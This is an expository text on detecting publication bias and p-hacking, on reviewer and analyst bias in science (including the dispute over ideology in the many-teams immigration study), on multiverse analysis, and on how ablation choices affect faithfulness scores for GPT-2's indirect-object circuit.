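John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos proposed another test in 2007, which checks whether a set of studies has more significant results than their statistical power would predict. The analyst estimates the true effect, usually from the published studies, and calculates each study's power to detect it. She then adds these powers together to get the expected number of significant results and compares it with the actual number.

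We can roughly estimate how many of the published antidepressant trials should have been positive by treating each as 150 patients divided equally between drug and placebo. With the journals' average effect of 0.41, each trial has a power of about 0.71, so about 36 of the 51 should have been positive. The articles reported 48. If the trials were independent, the chance of 48 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000. The true discrepancy is bigger, because the selection we are trying to detect also inflates the 0.41. With the FDA's average effect of 0.31, we would expect only about 24 positive trials.

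The test therefore detects a problem that the funnel plots didn't show, but it can't distinguish missing trials from switched outcomes. It also depends on a good estimate of power, which is hard to get if the true effect varies between studies. A small set of studies rarely gives a clear answer. If each of five studies has a power of 0.6, all five will be significant about 8% of the time even without any selection.

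The people who use the test can also select evidence. The psychologist Gregory Francis applied it to individual psychology papers and published critiques of those with too many successes. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, objected that Francis had not said how many papers he tested to find them. Someone who tests a hundred honest papers and reports only the few that fail is withholding results, as researchers do when they leave failed studies unpublished.

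### The p-curve

Simonsohn and two colleagues developed a method that needs only the significant results. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, in *P-Curve*, define the p-curve as the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies. If there is no true effect, the significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, for the same reason that Mendel's should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. If there is a true effect, very small p-values are more common than ones just under 0.05. Here is how 100 significant p-values would fall, on average, in three situations:

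| p-value | No effect, one test per study | No effect, smallest of five independent tests | True effect, power of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 20 | 22 | 54 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 20 | 18 | 7 |

Simonsohn and colleagues call a set of significant p-values right-skewed when more of them fall near 0 than near 0.05. They take this as a sign that the studies have "evidential value", meaning that selective reporting alone can't explain the results. A cluster of p-values just below 0.05 suggests p-hacking, because a researcher who keeps adjusting an analysis will often stop as soon as the result becomes significant.

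To test for evidential value, the current version of the method divides each significant p-value by 0.05. If there is no effect, the resulting numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It then converts each into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion of the curve to its left (written $\Phi^{-1}$), adds up the $k$ values and divides by $\sqrt{k}$:

$$Z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{p_i}{0.05}\right)$$

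A $Z$ below about −1.64 is significant evidence against the hypothesis that none of the studies has a true effect.

*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) points out that the p-curve ignores non-significant results even when they are available, so it doesn't directly test whether any are missing. Antidepressants have a real effect, so their published trials would probably give a right-skewed curve. That curve would correctly indicate an effect, but a doctor would learn nothing from it about the 23 unpublished trials.

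The shape of the curve isn't always a reliable sign either. In *Detecting Evidential Value and p-Hacking With the p-Curve Tool*, Erdfelder and Heck describe conditions in which studies with no effect produce a right-skewed curve, and others in which p-values pile up near 0.05 without p-hacking.

### Morey and Davis-Stober's criticism

Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, examined the mathematics of the test and recommended that researchers stop using it. One of their examples has three studies, with test statistics of 4, 3.4 and 1.964:

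| Test statistic | p-value | p-value divided by 0.05 | Normal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00006 | 0.0013 | −3.02 |
| 3.4 | 0.00067 | 0.0135 | −2.21 |
| 1.964 | 0.0495 | 0.9906 | 2.35 |

The normal values add up to −2.88, which gives a $Z$ of −1.66 and a p-value of 0.048, so the set has evidential value. Rounding the third study's 1.964 to 1.96 raises the last normal value to 3.76 and the p-value for the set to 0.198, so the set no longer has evidential value. A single p-value close enough to 0.05 can cancel any amount of evidence from the other studies.

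Simonsohn and colleagues added a second cutoff to the method, at 0.025, to guard against more ambitious p-hacking. Morey and Davis-Stober showed that, because of this cutoff, strengthening one study's result can change a set's classification from having evidential value to not having it.

They also object to the interpretation. A significant p-curve result shows only that at least one study in the set has a true effect. If only one of 50 studies has found a real effect, it would be odd to call the literature sound, yet researchers often draw this kind of conclusion. In the 186 papers they reviewed, 84% of the p-curve analyses found evidential value and only 4% found a lack of it.

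The result also depends on which studies are included. In 2017 two of the p-curve's developers analysed 34 studies of "power posing", the claim that standing in an expansive posture makes people bolder, and concluded that evidence for the effects was lacking. A year later one of the original power-posing researchers and two colleagues analysed 55 studies, including those 34, and found clear evidential value.

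### Replies and a dispute over simulations

Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepted that the method can behave in these ways but argued that it rarely does. He simulated sets of about ten studies and lowered every p-value by 0.001, which should strengthen the evidence. The p-curve result weakened in 0.2% to 2.8% of the simulations. He then added a study with a p-value of 0.04988 to each set, and the chance of detecting evidential value fell by at most 5 percentage points. A study with 35% power would produce a p-value that close to 0.05 only about once in 2,500 attempts. The p-curve software also shows how the result changes when the user removes the most extreme p-values, which reveals whether one study is responsible for it.

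These are good answers to the worry about sensitivity, as long as users look at the extra output. They don't affect the point that one real effect among many false ones can be enough.

Morey and Davis-Stober also disagree with Simonsohn about how accurately p-curve estimates average power. They constructed a case in which the true average was 66% and the p-curve estimate was 87%. Simonsohn simulated studies whose power varied widely and found an error of about one percentage point. He blamed the larger errors on studies with extremely high power.

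Ulrich Schimmack, who developed a competing method called the z-curve, thinks both sides chose simulations that suited them, which he calls "simulation hacking" in *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?* (2025). Morey and Davis-Stober simulated the variety of effects in a whole field, whereas Simonsohn simulated studies with power below 80%, as in a p-hacked literature. Schimmack's own simulations, in *the p curve z curve exchange* (2026), cover a range of cases. When the true effects hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the p-curve estimated average power at 44% when it was actually 43%. At a standard deviation of 0.35 it estimated 75% instead of 65%, and at 0.55 it estimated 88% instead of 73%. Schimmack wants people to use his method instead, but his table includes conditions in which the p-curve does well, so it is more informative than a single favourable case.

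The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with the mathematical criticism of the p-curve but never thought of it as a formal test. In his blog post *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure* (2025), he calls it a useful rhetorical tool because it makes selective reporting vivid, by comparing published p-values with those we would expect if researchers reported everything. He would not use it to judge whether a literature is sound, and prefers to go back to the original, unselected data, as Turner and colleagues did.

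### Why p-hacking is hard to detect

In the table of p-values above, the middle column describes researchers who study an effect that doesn't exist, run five tests each and report the smallest p-value. About 23% of them get a significant result. Smaller values are slightly more common among their significant p-values, as they would be for a weak true effect, so the p-values don't cluster near 0.05. With 20 tests each, 28% of the significant p-values would be below 0.01 and 13% between 0.04 and 0.05.

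*The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) shows that if researchers report the smallest of several p-values, the curve of reported p-values still falls smoothly as p increases, with no jump at 0.05, so tests that look for a rise or a jump have no power. P-hacking is easier to detect when researchers stop at the first significant result, especially if their successive analyses are nearly identical.

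Some better tests use further limits that *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) derived for the shape of the curve when nobody has p-hacked. When the p-values come from t-tests, these limits include a maximum height at each point, and both kinds of p-hacking can push the curve above it. But *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that some selective reporting is undetectable by any test of this sort, and that when true effects vary enough, no test is likely to detect a small amount of it. The paper warns against taking a smooth curve as evidence of honesty.

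Very large studies pose a different problem. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) reviews estimates of how much the pandemic set pupils back, some of them from commercial learning platforms with millions of observations. At that size almost any difference is highly significant, so researchers don't need to p-hack to get below 0.05, and the p-curve can't show whether they reported results selectively. The study also used a caliper test, which compares the number of results just inside and just outside the significance threshold, and found little consistent sign of bunching. Researchers with this much data can still choose whichever analysis gives the larger effect, and neither test would reveal it.

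### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Preregistration gives other fields something like the FDA's file. Researchers put a dated record of their hypothesis and analysis plan in a public archive before they see the data. They may still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which results came from the plan. Preregistration doesn't show that the plan was good, or that another team would have chosen the same analysis.

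A Registered Report goes further by having the journal decide, before the study is done, whether to publish it. The researchers submit their question and methods, and reviewers judge those. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the article whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Publication then gives neither the researchers nor the editor a reason to prefer a positive result. More than 300 journals offered the format by November 2021, according to Turner and colleagues' update, but few major medical journals had adopted it.

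*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Factors other than bias probably explain part of the gap. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted, and replications were rare among the standard articles. Even so, only about half of the Registered Reports that tested new ideas found support for them. Researchers may also choose the format for risky hypotheses because they can publish whatever the result, and those who choose it may be more careful than average.

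These objections help to explain why the figure for Registered Reports is low, but not why the other is so high. If a proportion $\pi$ of hypotheses are true, the share of positive results without any selection should be

$$\pi\times\text{power}+(1-\pi)\times 0.05$$

If studies have 80% power, a 44% share of positive results means that about half of the hypotheses were true, which is believable. A 96% share is impossible at that power, even if every hypothesis is true. To reach it honestly, psychologists would need nearly all their hypotheses to be true and their studies to have at least 96% power, and few people think either is the case.

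### Departures from the plan

A preregistered plan protects readers only if somebody compares it with the published article. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies from *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. One other study reported all its departures from the plan, and nine reported none. Most of the departures concerned sample size, exclusions or the statistical analysis.

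Van den Akker and colleagues (2023), in *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology*, compared 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. More than half of the studies omitted at least one planned hypothesis, and more than half added at least one. The team expected the added hypotheses to produce significant results more often than the planned ones but did not find good evidence that they did, so some of the changes may have been careless or harmless. Departing from the plan can also improve a study, for example when the data violate an assumption of the planned test, and a researcher who explains the change has done nothing wrong.

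Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 that were not preregistered. The preregistered ones had larger samples but about as many positive results, which is very different from the gap that Scheel and colleagues found for Registered Reports. One likely reason is that an ordinary preregistration doesn't oblige anyone to publish. A researcher can register a plan, get a negative result and leave it unpublished, and nobody will notice unless somebody searches the archive for plans without articles.

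## Scientists given the same evidence: reviewers and rival analysis teams

Researchers can give several scientists the same evidence and vary either its conclusion or the views of the people judging it. They cannot do this for the 1919 eclipse, which nobody can repeat with astronomers who hoped Newton was right, but they have done it with journal reviewers and teams of data analysts. Psychologists have also sat in on laboratory meetings to see what scientists do when a result surprises them.

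### Reviewers who read the same methods

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to referee a manuscript about whether rewards reduce people's interest in an activity. Every copy described the same procedure, but the results were positive, negative, mixed or missing. The reviewers were behaviourists, so they had a clear view of how the results should turn out, and they strongly favoured manuscripts that agreed with it. Reviewers given the same manuscript also agreed little with one another.

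Mahoney had accidentally left a small mistake in every copy. About 71% of reviewers noticed it when the results contradicted their views, compared with 25% when the results supported them. Each version went to only a small group, so these percentages are rough, but they are direct evidence of the uneven checking described earlier.

EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a note from an association of science editors, summarises a larger trial. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a report on a clinical trial, one showing a difference between treatments and the other showing none. Reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97% of the time and the no-difference version 80% of the time. They found an average of 0.41 planted errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. They also scored the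 positive version's methods higher, at 8.2 out of 10 compared with 7.5, although the two methods sections were identical.

Reviewers who prefer positive results may just find null results dull, without favouring any particular theory. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe two experiments that come closer to testing whether researchers favour a particular conclusion. In the first, Abramowitz and colleagues showed psychologists a study of student activists who had occupied a campus building. The activists had higher well-being than other students in one version of the study and lower well-being in the other. Left-leaning psychologists ranked the study significantly higher when the activists had higher well-being. In the second, Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to judge the design of a fictitious study on relations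 between majority and minority groups. Those who read a left-liberal conclusion thought the design was better.

Earlier experiments may have exaggerated the problem. According to Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results*, a later preregistered experiment found that reviewers do prefer significant results, but not by a huge amount. Similar studies from 1982 and 2010 had found larger effects. Publication bias could explain some of the difference, since striking evidence of biased reviewing is easier to publish than a null result.

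### Prior belief and ratings of quality

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested the effect of belief more directly. In his first study, advanced graduate students in the sciences read background material that gave them a weak or strong belief about an invented scientific question, then rated research reports that agreed or disagreed with that belief. In the second, he surveyed working scientists who disagreed about whether extrasensory perception exists.

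Both groups rated reports that agreed with their beliefs as better research. In the first study, the effect was larger among students with stronger beliefs. In both studies, it was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly. A reader's suspicions have less influence on specific judgements, because the reader can find the answer in the report.

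A weakness of the second study is that parapsychologists and sceptics differ in their training and in the papers they have read, as well as in their beliefs, so either group might be better at spotting a bad experiment. Experiments that assign beliefs to participants avoid this problem. In another experiment of this kind, *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, some people read evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and others read evidence that they were warm-blooded. Both groups came to believe strongly in the theory they had read about. Although they had no stake in the question and had held the belief for only a few minutes, they then found new data more believable when it fitted that theory.

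### Unexpected results in working laboratories

Unlike reviewers, who usually judge other people's work once, laboratory scientists can repeat an experiment. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar attended molecular biologists' weekly meetings to record how they used this opportunity. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), including Dunbar, found that more than half of the results were not what the scientists had predicted. The scientists first blamed the method for nearly nine in ten of these unexpected results. When they followed one up and it recurred, they changed their theory in about six cases out of ten.

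Fugelsang's group found a similar pattern when they gave students a simulated research problem. The students discounted data that contradicted the theory they had been given, but they discounted it much less after seeing it repeatedly.

Blaming the method at first and accepting the result when it recurs is roughly the right response in the earlier example of the faulty instrument. But we can't tell from the counts how often the method really was at fault, or how many faults went unnoticed because they produced the expected result.

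Baker (1994), who analysed four meetings of an immunology laboratory, pointed out that many psychologists had found that people doing science-like tasks ignore findings that contradict their hypotheses, while others had found that people concentrate on unexpected findings. Both can be true of the same person. For example, a scientist may discuss a surprising result for an hour, but only to look for a fault in the apparatus.

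Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors’ biases*, measured how often people detect their own coding errors. They gave applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation a programming task in which a particular error was easy to make. Applicants who made the error saw either an expected or an unexpected result, at random, and were about 20% more likely to detect the error when the result was unexpected. The applicants presumably wanted the job and had no reason to prefer one answer, so expectation alone was enough to affect how well they checked their code.

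### Seventy teams and one brain-imaging dataset

Reviewers can only accept or reject an analysis that someone else has chosen. To see how much the choice of analysis matters, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about whether activity in a particular region rose or fell with the possible gain or loss. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* notes that no two teams prepared the images in the same way.

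The teams largely agreed about four of the hypotheses. 84% reported a significant result for one, and only about 6% did for each of the other three. For the remaining five, the figure was between 21% and 37%. If only the teams with significant results had published, each of these five hypotheses would have had 15 to 26 papers in its favour and none against.

The teams disagreed less than these percentages suggest. Many teams that reached opposite conclusions had produced similar maps of brain activity, and they differed mainly in where they drew the line between activity and noise. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also let researchers bet on how many teams would confirm each hypothesis. The researchers overestimated the number, including people who had analysed the data themselves.

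In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 groups or individuals analysed the same data from a technique that measures brain activity with light. At least 80% of them agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group. They agreed more on hypotheses that earlier papers strongly supported. Those effects may be easier to detect, but analysts who know the accepted answer may also keep working until they find it.

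None of this is evidence of bias by itself, because the teams could have disagreed even if they had made their choices at random. Showing bias requires connecting the disagreement with what the analysts wanted or expected to find.

### Immigration and support for social programmes

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to make this connection in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether more immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. All the teams used the same international surveys. Before starting, the researchers answered questions about their expertise and their views on immigration, and then reproduced an earlier study that had mostly found no effect.

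The teams estimated more than 1,200 statistical models. Breznau and Borjas report in *Yes, Science Has a Political Bias Problem* that more than half of the models showed no clear effect, a quarter suggested that immigration reduces support, and 17% suggested that it increases support. The teams drew 89 conclusions, rejecting the hypothesis in 54, supporting it in 23 and calling it untestable with these data in 12.

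Breznau and colleagues found that the teams' modelling choices, expertise and views explained little of this variation. They concluded that even careful researchers with no incentive to distort their results may fail to agree.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thought this too pessimistic. The surveys offered two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, covering areas from pensions to housing, so the teams were testing several hypotheses. Most of their estimates were also close to zero, as were those in the study they had reproduced, and the two sets of estimates varied by about the same amount. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variation, enough for teams to reach opposite conclusions.

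The other 89% was variation among models run by the same team. An ordinary paper might include only one or two of those models, so a team could get the answer it favoured by choosing among its own results, without needing an unusual method.

### Did the teams' views predict their estimates?

The economist George Borjas downloaded the data and suspected that Breznau and colleagues had missed an effect of ideology because they adjusted for each team's methods when comparing teams with different views. If opposition to immigration led teams to choose a method that gives low estimates, their views would seem to make no difference in a comparison of only the teams that used that method.

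Borjas and Breznau then reanalysed the data together, leaving the modelling choices out of the adjustment. They classified 71 teams by whether their members wanted immigration laws relaxed or made tougher:

| Team's view of immigration | Teams | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams | Average referee score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0 | 0.35 |
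| Opposed | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |

A positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social programmes. The simple averages for teams in favour of immigration and teams opposed to it differ by 0.033. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size, the gap grew to 0.085, with a p-value of 0.008. This is like moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the adjusted estimates. Of the estimates from teams opposed to immigration, 11.9% were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% of those from teams in favour.

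The dataset recorded 103 modelling decisions, and Borjas and Breznau attributed much of the gap to combinations of five:

- whether to combine the survey questions about different programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by net migration each year
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
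- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Only teams opposed to immigration used the combinations with the lowest average estimates, and only teams in favour used those with the highest. By one calculation these five decisions explain 68% of the gap, and by another 54%. The calculation is partly circular because Borjas and Breznau scored each combination by averaging the estimates of the teams that used it. If only one team used a combination, the score is that team's average, so it will appear to explain the team's result whatever the real reason for it.

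The referee scores come from other participants, who judged descriptions of the models without seeing the results. They preferred the moderate teams' models. Borjas and Breznau suggest that referees may have liked conventional methods, which aren't necessarily the most accurate.

Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory. Only nine teams opposed immigration, and some researchers may have hidden such views from the organisers. The data also don't show which models each team tried and abandoned. Researchers may innocently have stopped looking once they had a result that made sense to them.

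### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. They found that the adjustment for academic discipline had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they changed the coding to include these teams, the effect was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weighting from the 2022 paper.

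The four teams stayed in the data, but adjusting for discipline kept their estimates from affecting the result for ideology. The adjustment gives each category of team its own baseline and compares teams only with others in the same category, so a team alone in its category can't be compared with any other. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the dispute, explains that each of the four was alone in its category because of how Borjas and Breznau had defined the disciplines. It also quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's objection that if an effect is close to zero until the analyst adds a control, the analyst needs a theoretical reason for adding it. Borjas and Breznau had said they included discipline because training may affect both a researcher's politics and her methods, but they hadn't explained why including it should make the effect so much larger.

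Breznau and Borjas reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error and that nothing needs correcting. Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile, a record that Breznau and Borjas consider too one-sided to be unbiased. The record may reflect bias, but people who check other researchers' work usually start with results they already doubt. Either way, readers can verify what happened to the four teams without knowing the critics' record.

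*The new rule in economics* (2026), a post from Andrew Gelman's blog, makes fun of both sides' significance thresholds. The original paper put a star beside results with p-values below 0.10, and the reply raised the threshold to 0.20. The joke is a little unfair to the main result, whose p-value was 0.008, but that p-value depends on the disputed adjustment.

Ideology may still have an effect, but this dataset is weak evidence for it. If the result depends on how the analyst classifies four of the 71 teams, we can't learn much from it about scientists in general.

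### Multiverse analysis

A researcher facing so many choices can run a multiverse analysis, in which she runs every defensible analysis of a dataset and reports the full range of results. For example, five two-way choices like those in the immigration study can be combined in 2⁵ = 32 ways.

Imagine that one set of options gives an estimate of −0.13. Switching the first choice adds 0.02, and switching the others adds 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. If these changes simply add up, the 32 estimates look like this:

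| Estimate | Number of analyses |
|---|---|
| −0.13 to −0.07 | 5 |
| −0.05 to −0.01 | 8 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 9 |
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 7 |
| 0.13 to 0.17 | 3 |

If every estimate has a standard error of 0.08, only the largest is significant (p = 0.03). A researcher who hopes for a positive effect could publish 0.17, one who hopes for a negative effect could publish −0.13, and both could defend each of their five choices. A reader who sees all 32 results, with a median of 0.02 and 13 negative estimates, will probably conclude that the data don't show much either way.

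The effects of real analysis choices don't simply add up. In the immigration data, no single decision mattered much, and the large differences came from particular combinations. A researcher who checks her result by changing one choice at a time could therefore miss these differences. A specification curve helps by plotting the estimates from lowest to highest and marking the choices behind each one. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* points out that economists and climate scientists were already reporting ranges of results from different models before such methods had these names.

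Someone still has to decide which analyses are defensible. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models, combining the specifications in their own tables, and found an effect of ideology with a p-value below 0.10 in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found no significant effect in 81. Both pairs used the same data but disagreed about which models to include. Neither proportion is the probability that the effect exists. An analyst can raise the proportion of models that support her view by adding a hundred slight variations of one she likes, without any new evidence.

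### When extra scrutiny is reasonable

Koehler offered a Bayesian defence of his scientists' rationality, although he also gave reasons against judging research in this way. Its reasoning is the same as in the example of the faulty instrument, with a surprising study in place of a surprising reading. The defence also applies to Mahoney's reviewers, and even to the identical methods sections in the orthopaedic trial, because a written description never mentions everything that could have gone wrong.

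An experiment that changes only a study's conclusion can't separate bias from reasonable suspicion. Comparing believers with sceptics can't either, since each side may be reasoning correctly from different prior beliefs. Assigning beliefs to participants rules out differences in competence, but those who read that dinosaurs were cold-blooded had received evidence for that belief and could reasonably use it.

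Specific questions are more useful than general ratings for detecting bias. Whether a report describes proper randomisation doesn't depend on how the experiment turned out, so a reader who changes her answer when the conclusion changes has made a mistake. Koehler's effect was smaller for such questions, which suggests that some of the difference in the general ratings came from reasonable suspicion.

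An experimenter could also ask reviewers beforehand how probable they think the theory is and how often studies of this type go wrong. She could then calculate how much a contrary result should lower their confidence and compare that with how much it did. Repeated results provide a rougher version of this test, because reasonable doubts about a method should weaken as independent experiments agree, as the molecular biologists' doubts mostly did.

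A cleaner test would separate what people want from what they expect. An experimenter could toss a coin to decide whether each analyst receives a bonus for a high estimate or a low one. The toss is unrelated to the true answer, so any difference between the two groups would be bias. The immigration study came fairly close to this test, because the organisers asked about policy preferences separately from belief in the hypothesis. Borjas and Breznau report that their result was the same when they adjusted for that belief, though this doesn't resolve the objection about the four teams.

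Checking surprising results more thoroughly than expected ones may be reasonable, but it can still bias a literature, even when nobody prefers one answer, as with Ferman and Finamor's applicants. A laboratory could correct for this by checking a random sample of its expected results as thoroughly as the surprising ones.

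## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and the choices behind its score

The immigration teams reached different answers from the same surveys because each chose its own method. Researchers who explain how a neural network works can also choose how to test their explanation. The best-studied example concerns GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported in *Interpretability in the Wild* that a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads achieves 87% of the model's performance on one simple grammatical task. Later researchers tested the same circuit in slightly different ways and got scores from well below 87% to well above 100%.

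### How a transformer predicts the next word

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through 12 layers. In each layer, several components take the lists as input and add their output to them. A component's activations are the numbers it produces while the model processes a text.

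Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then copies information mostly from the tokens with the largest weights. Researchers say that the head "attends to" those tokens. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's list of numbers separately.

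Every component adds its output to the same lists, so any later component can read it. We can therefore draw the model as a network, with components as nodes and a connection, or edge, from each node to every later one.

At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A higher logit means that the model considers the token a more probable next word. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

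$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary})-\text{logit}(\text{John})=\ln\frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$$

If the difference is 0, the two names are equally probable. If it is 3.56, Mary is about 35 times as probable as John.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

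To test whether a circuit's components and connections carry out the task, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, replacing those activations with values that contain no information about the answer. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit then reproduces the whole model's behaviour. In this case, the circuit is faithful if Mary still scores higher than the other name by about the same margin as in the whole model.

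The simplest replacement value is zero. But later components may depend on a head's usual output, so zeroing it can disrupt parts of the model that have nothing to do with choosing a name. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, replacing each activation with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. These averages preserve the template's grammar, including the fact that a name should come next, but not which name appeared twice. A third method, resample ablation, uses the activation from one other sentence.

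### How Wang and colleagues found the circuit

They worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence, but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three different names, and let the replacement affect only the part of the model they were investigating. If the logit difference fell sharply, the path from that head to that part mattered.

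They began with the heads that affect the logits directly. Three of these raised the right name's logit and two lowered it. Next they looked for heads that influence where those three attend, and then for heads that supply information to that second group. The finished circuit has seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
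| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition, using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
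| Backup name movers | 8 | Replace the name movers if those are ablated |

Together the heads carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the heads behaved as labelled. For the name movers, they calculated each head's output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

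*Interpretability in the Wild* reports finding the backup heads by accident. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They kept the eight backup heads whose effect exceeded 2%, and said this choice was arbitrary but the exact selection made little difference. The abstract on the conference's website gives 28 heads instead of 26, so the circuit's boundary evidently moved between versions.

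### Calculating the 87%

With everything outside the circuit ablated, the average logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, or 3.10. The score is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{\text{circuit's average logit difference}}{\text{full model's average logit difference}}=\frac{3.10}{3.56}\approx 0.87$$

A logit difference of 3.10 makes Mary about 22 times as probable as John, compared with 35 times for the full model.

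The circuit includes each of its 26 heads only at particular positions in the sentence, such as the second "John", and these make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. But Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The score of 87% therefore measures the 26 heads and all the MLPs together.

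### The authors' own tests

A high score doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model had two identical circuits for the same task, either one would score well alone, but an explanation based on only one would be incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore tested for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, both should perform about equally well.

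The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or one whole group at a time. But when they searched for the sets that would most damage their explanation, they found one that left a gap of 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly as large as the original logit difference. They reported this failure and said they could not interpret most of the sets from this search.

The minimality test checked whether the circuit contained unnecessary heads. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head important. Every head passed, although removing some of them changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

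Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. They published the larger circuit despite its worse score because the smaller one did worse on the easier completeness tests. Both circuits failed the hardest test about equally badly.

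### Six choices in every ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, described an ablation test as a combination of six choices:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Heads and MLPs, a head's separate inputs, single neurons, or learned features |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
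| Replacement value | Zero, an average, a value from another prompt, or noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those outside the circuit |
| Direction | Damage a run on the original prompt, or repair a run on a changed one |
| Which part | The circuit, or everything outside it |

These options can be combined in 384 ways, though not all of them make sense. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

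They then tested the indirect-object circuit while changing one detail at a time. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Taking replacement values from another sentence instead of an average lowered the score, though the drop was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating every token position, including those where the circuit is supposed to operate, also lowered the score.

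The result for edges is particularly awkward because Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating nodes. After nodes are ablated, the remaining heads can still exchange information through connections outside the circuit. A test of edges blocks those connections, so it tests their claim more closely. When Miller and colleagues ran this test at the specified token positions with mean ablation, the median score was well over 100%.

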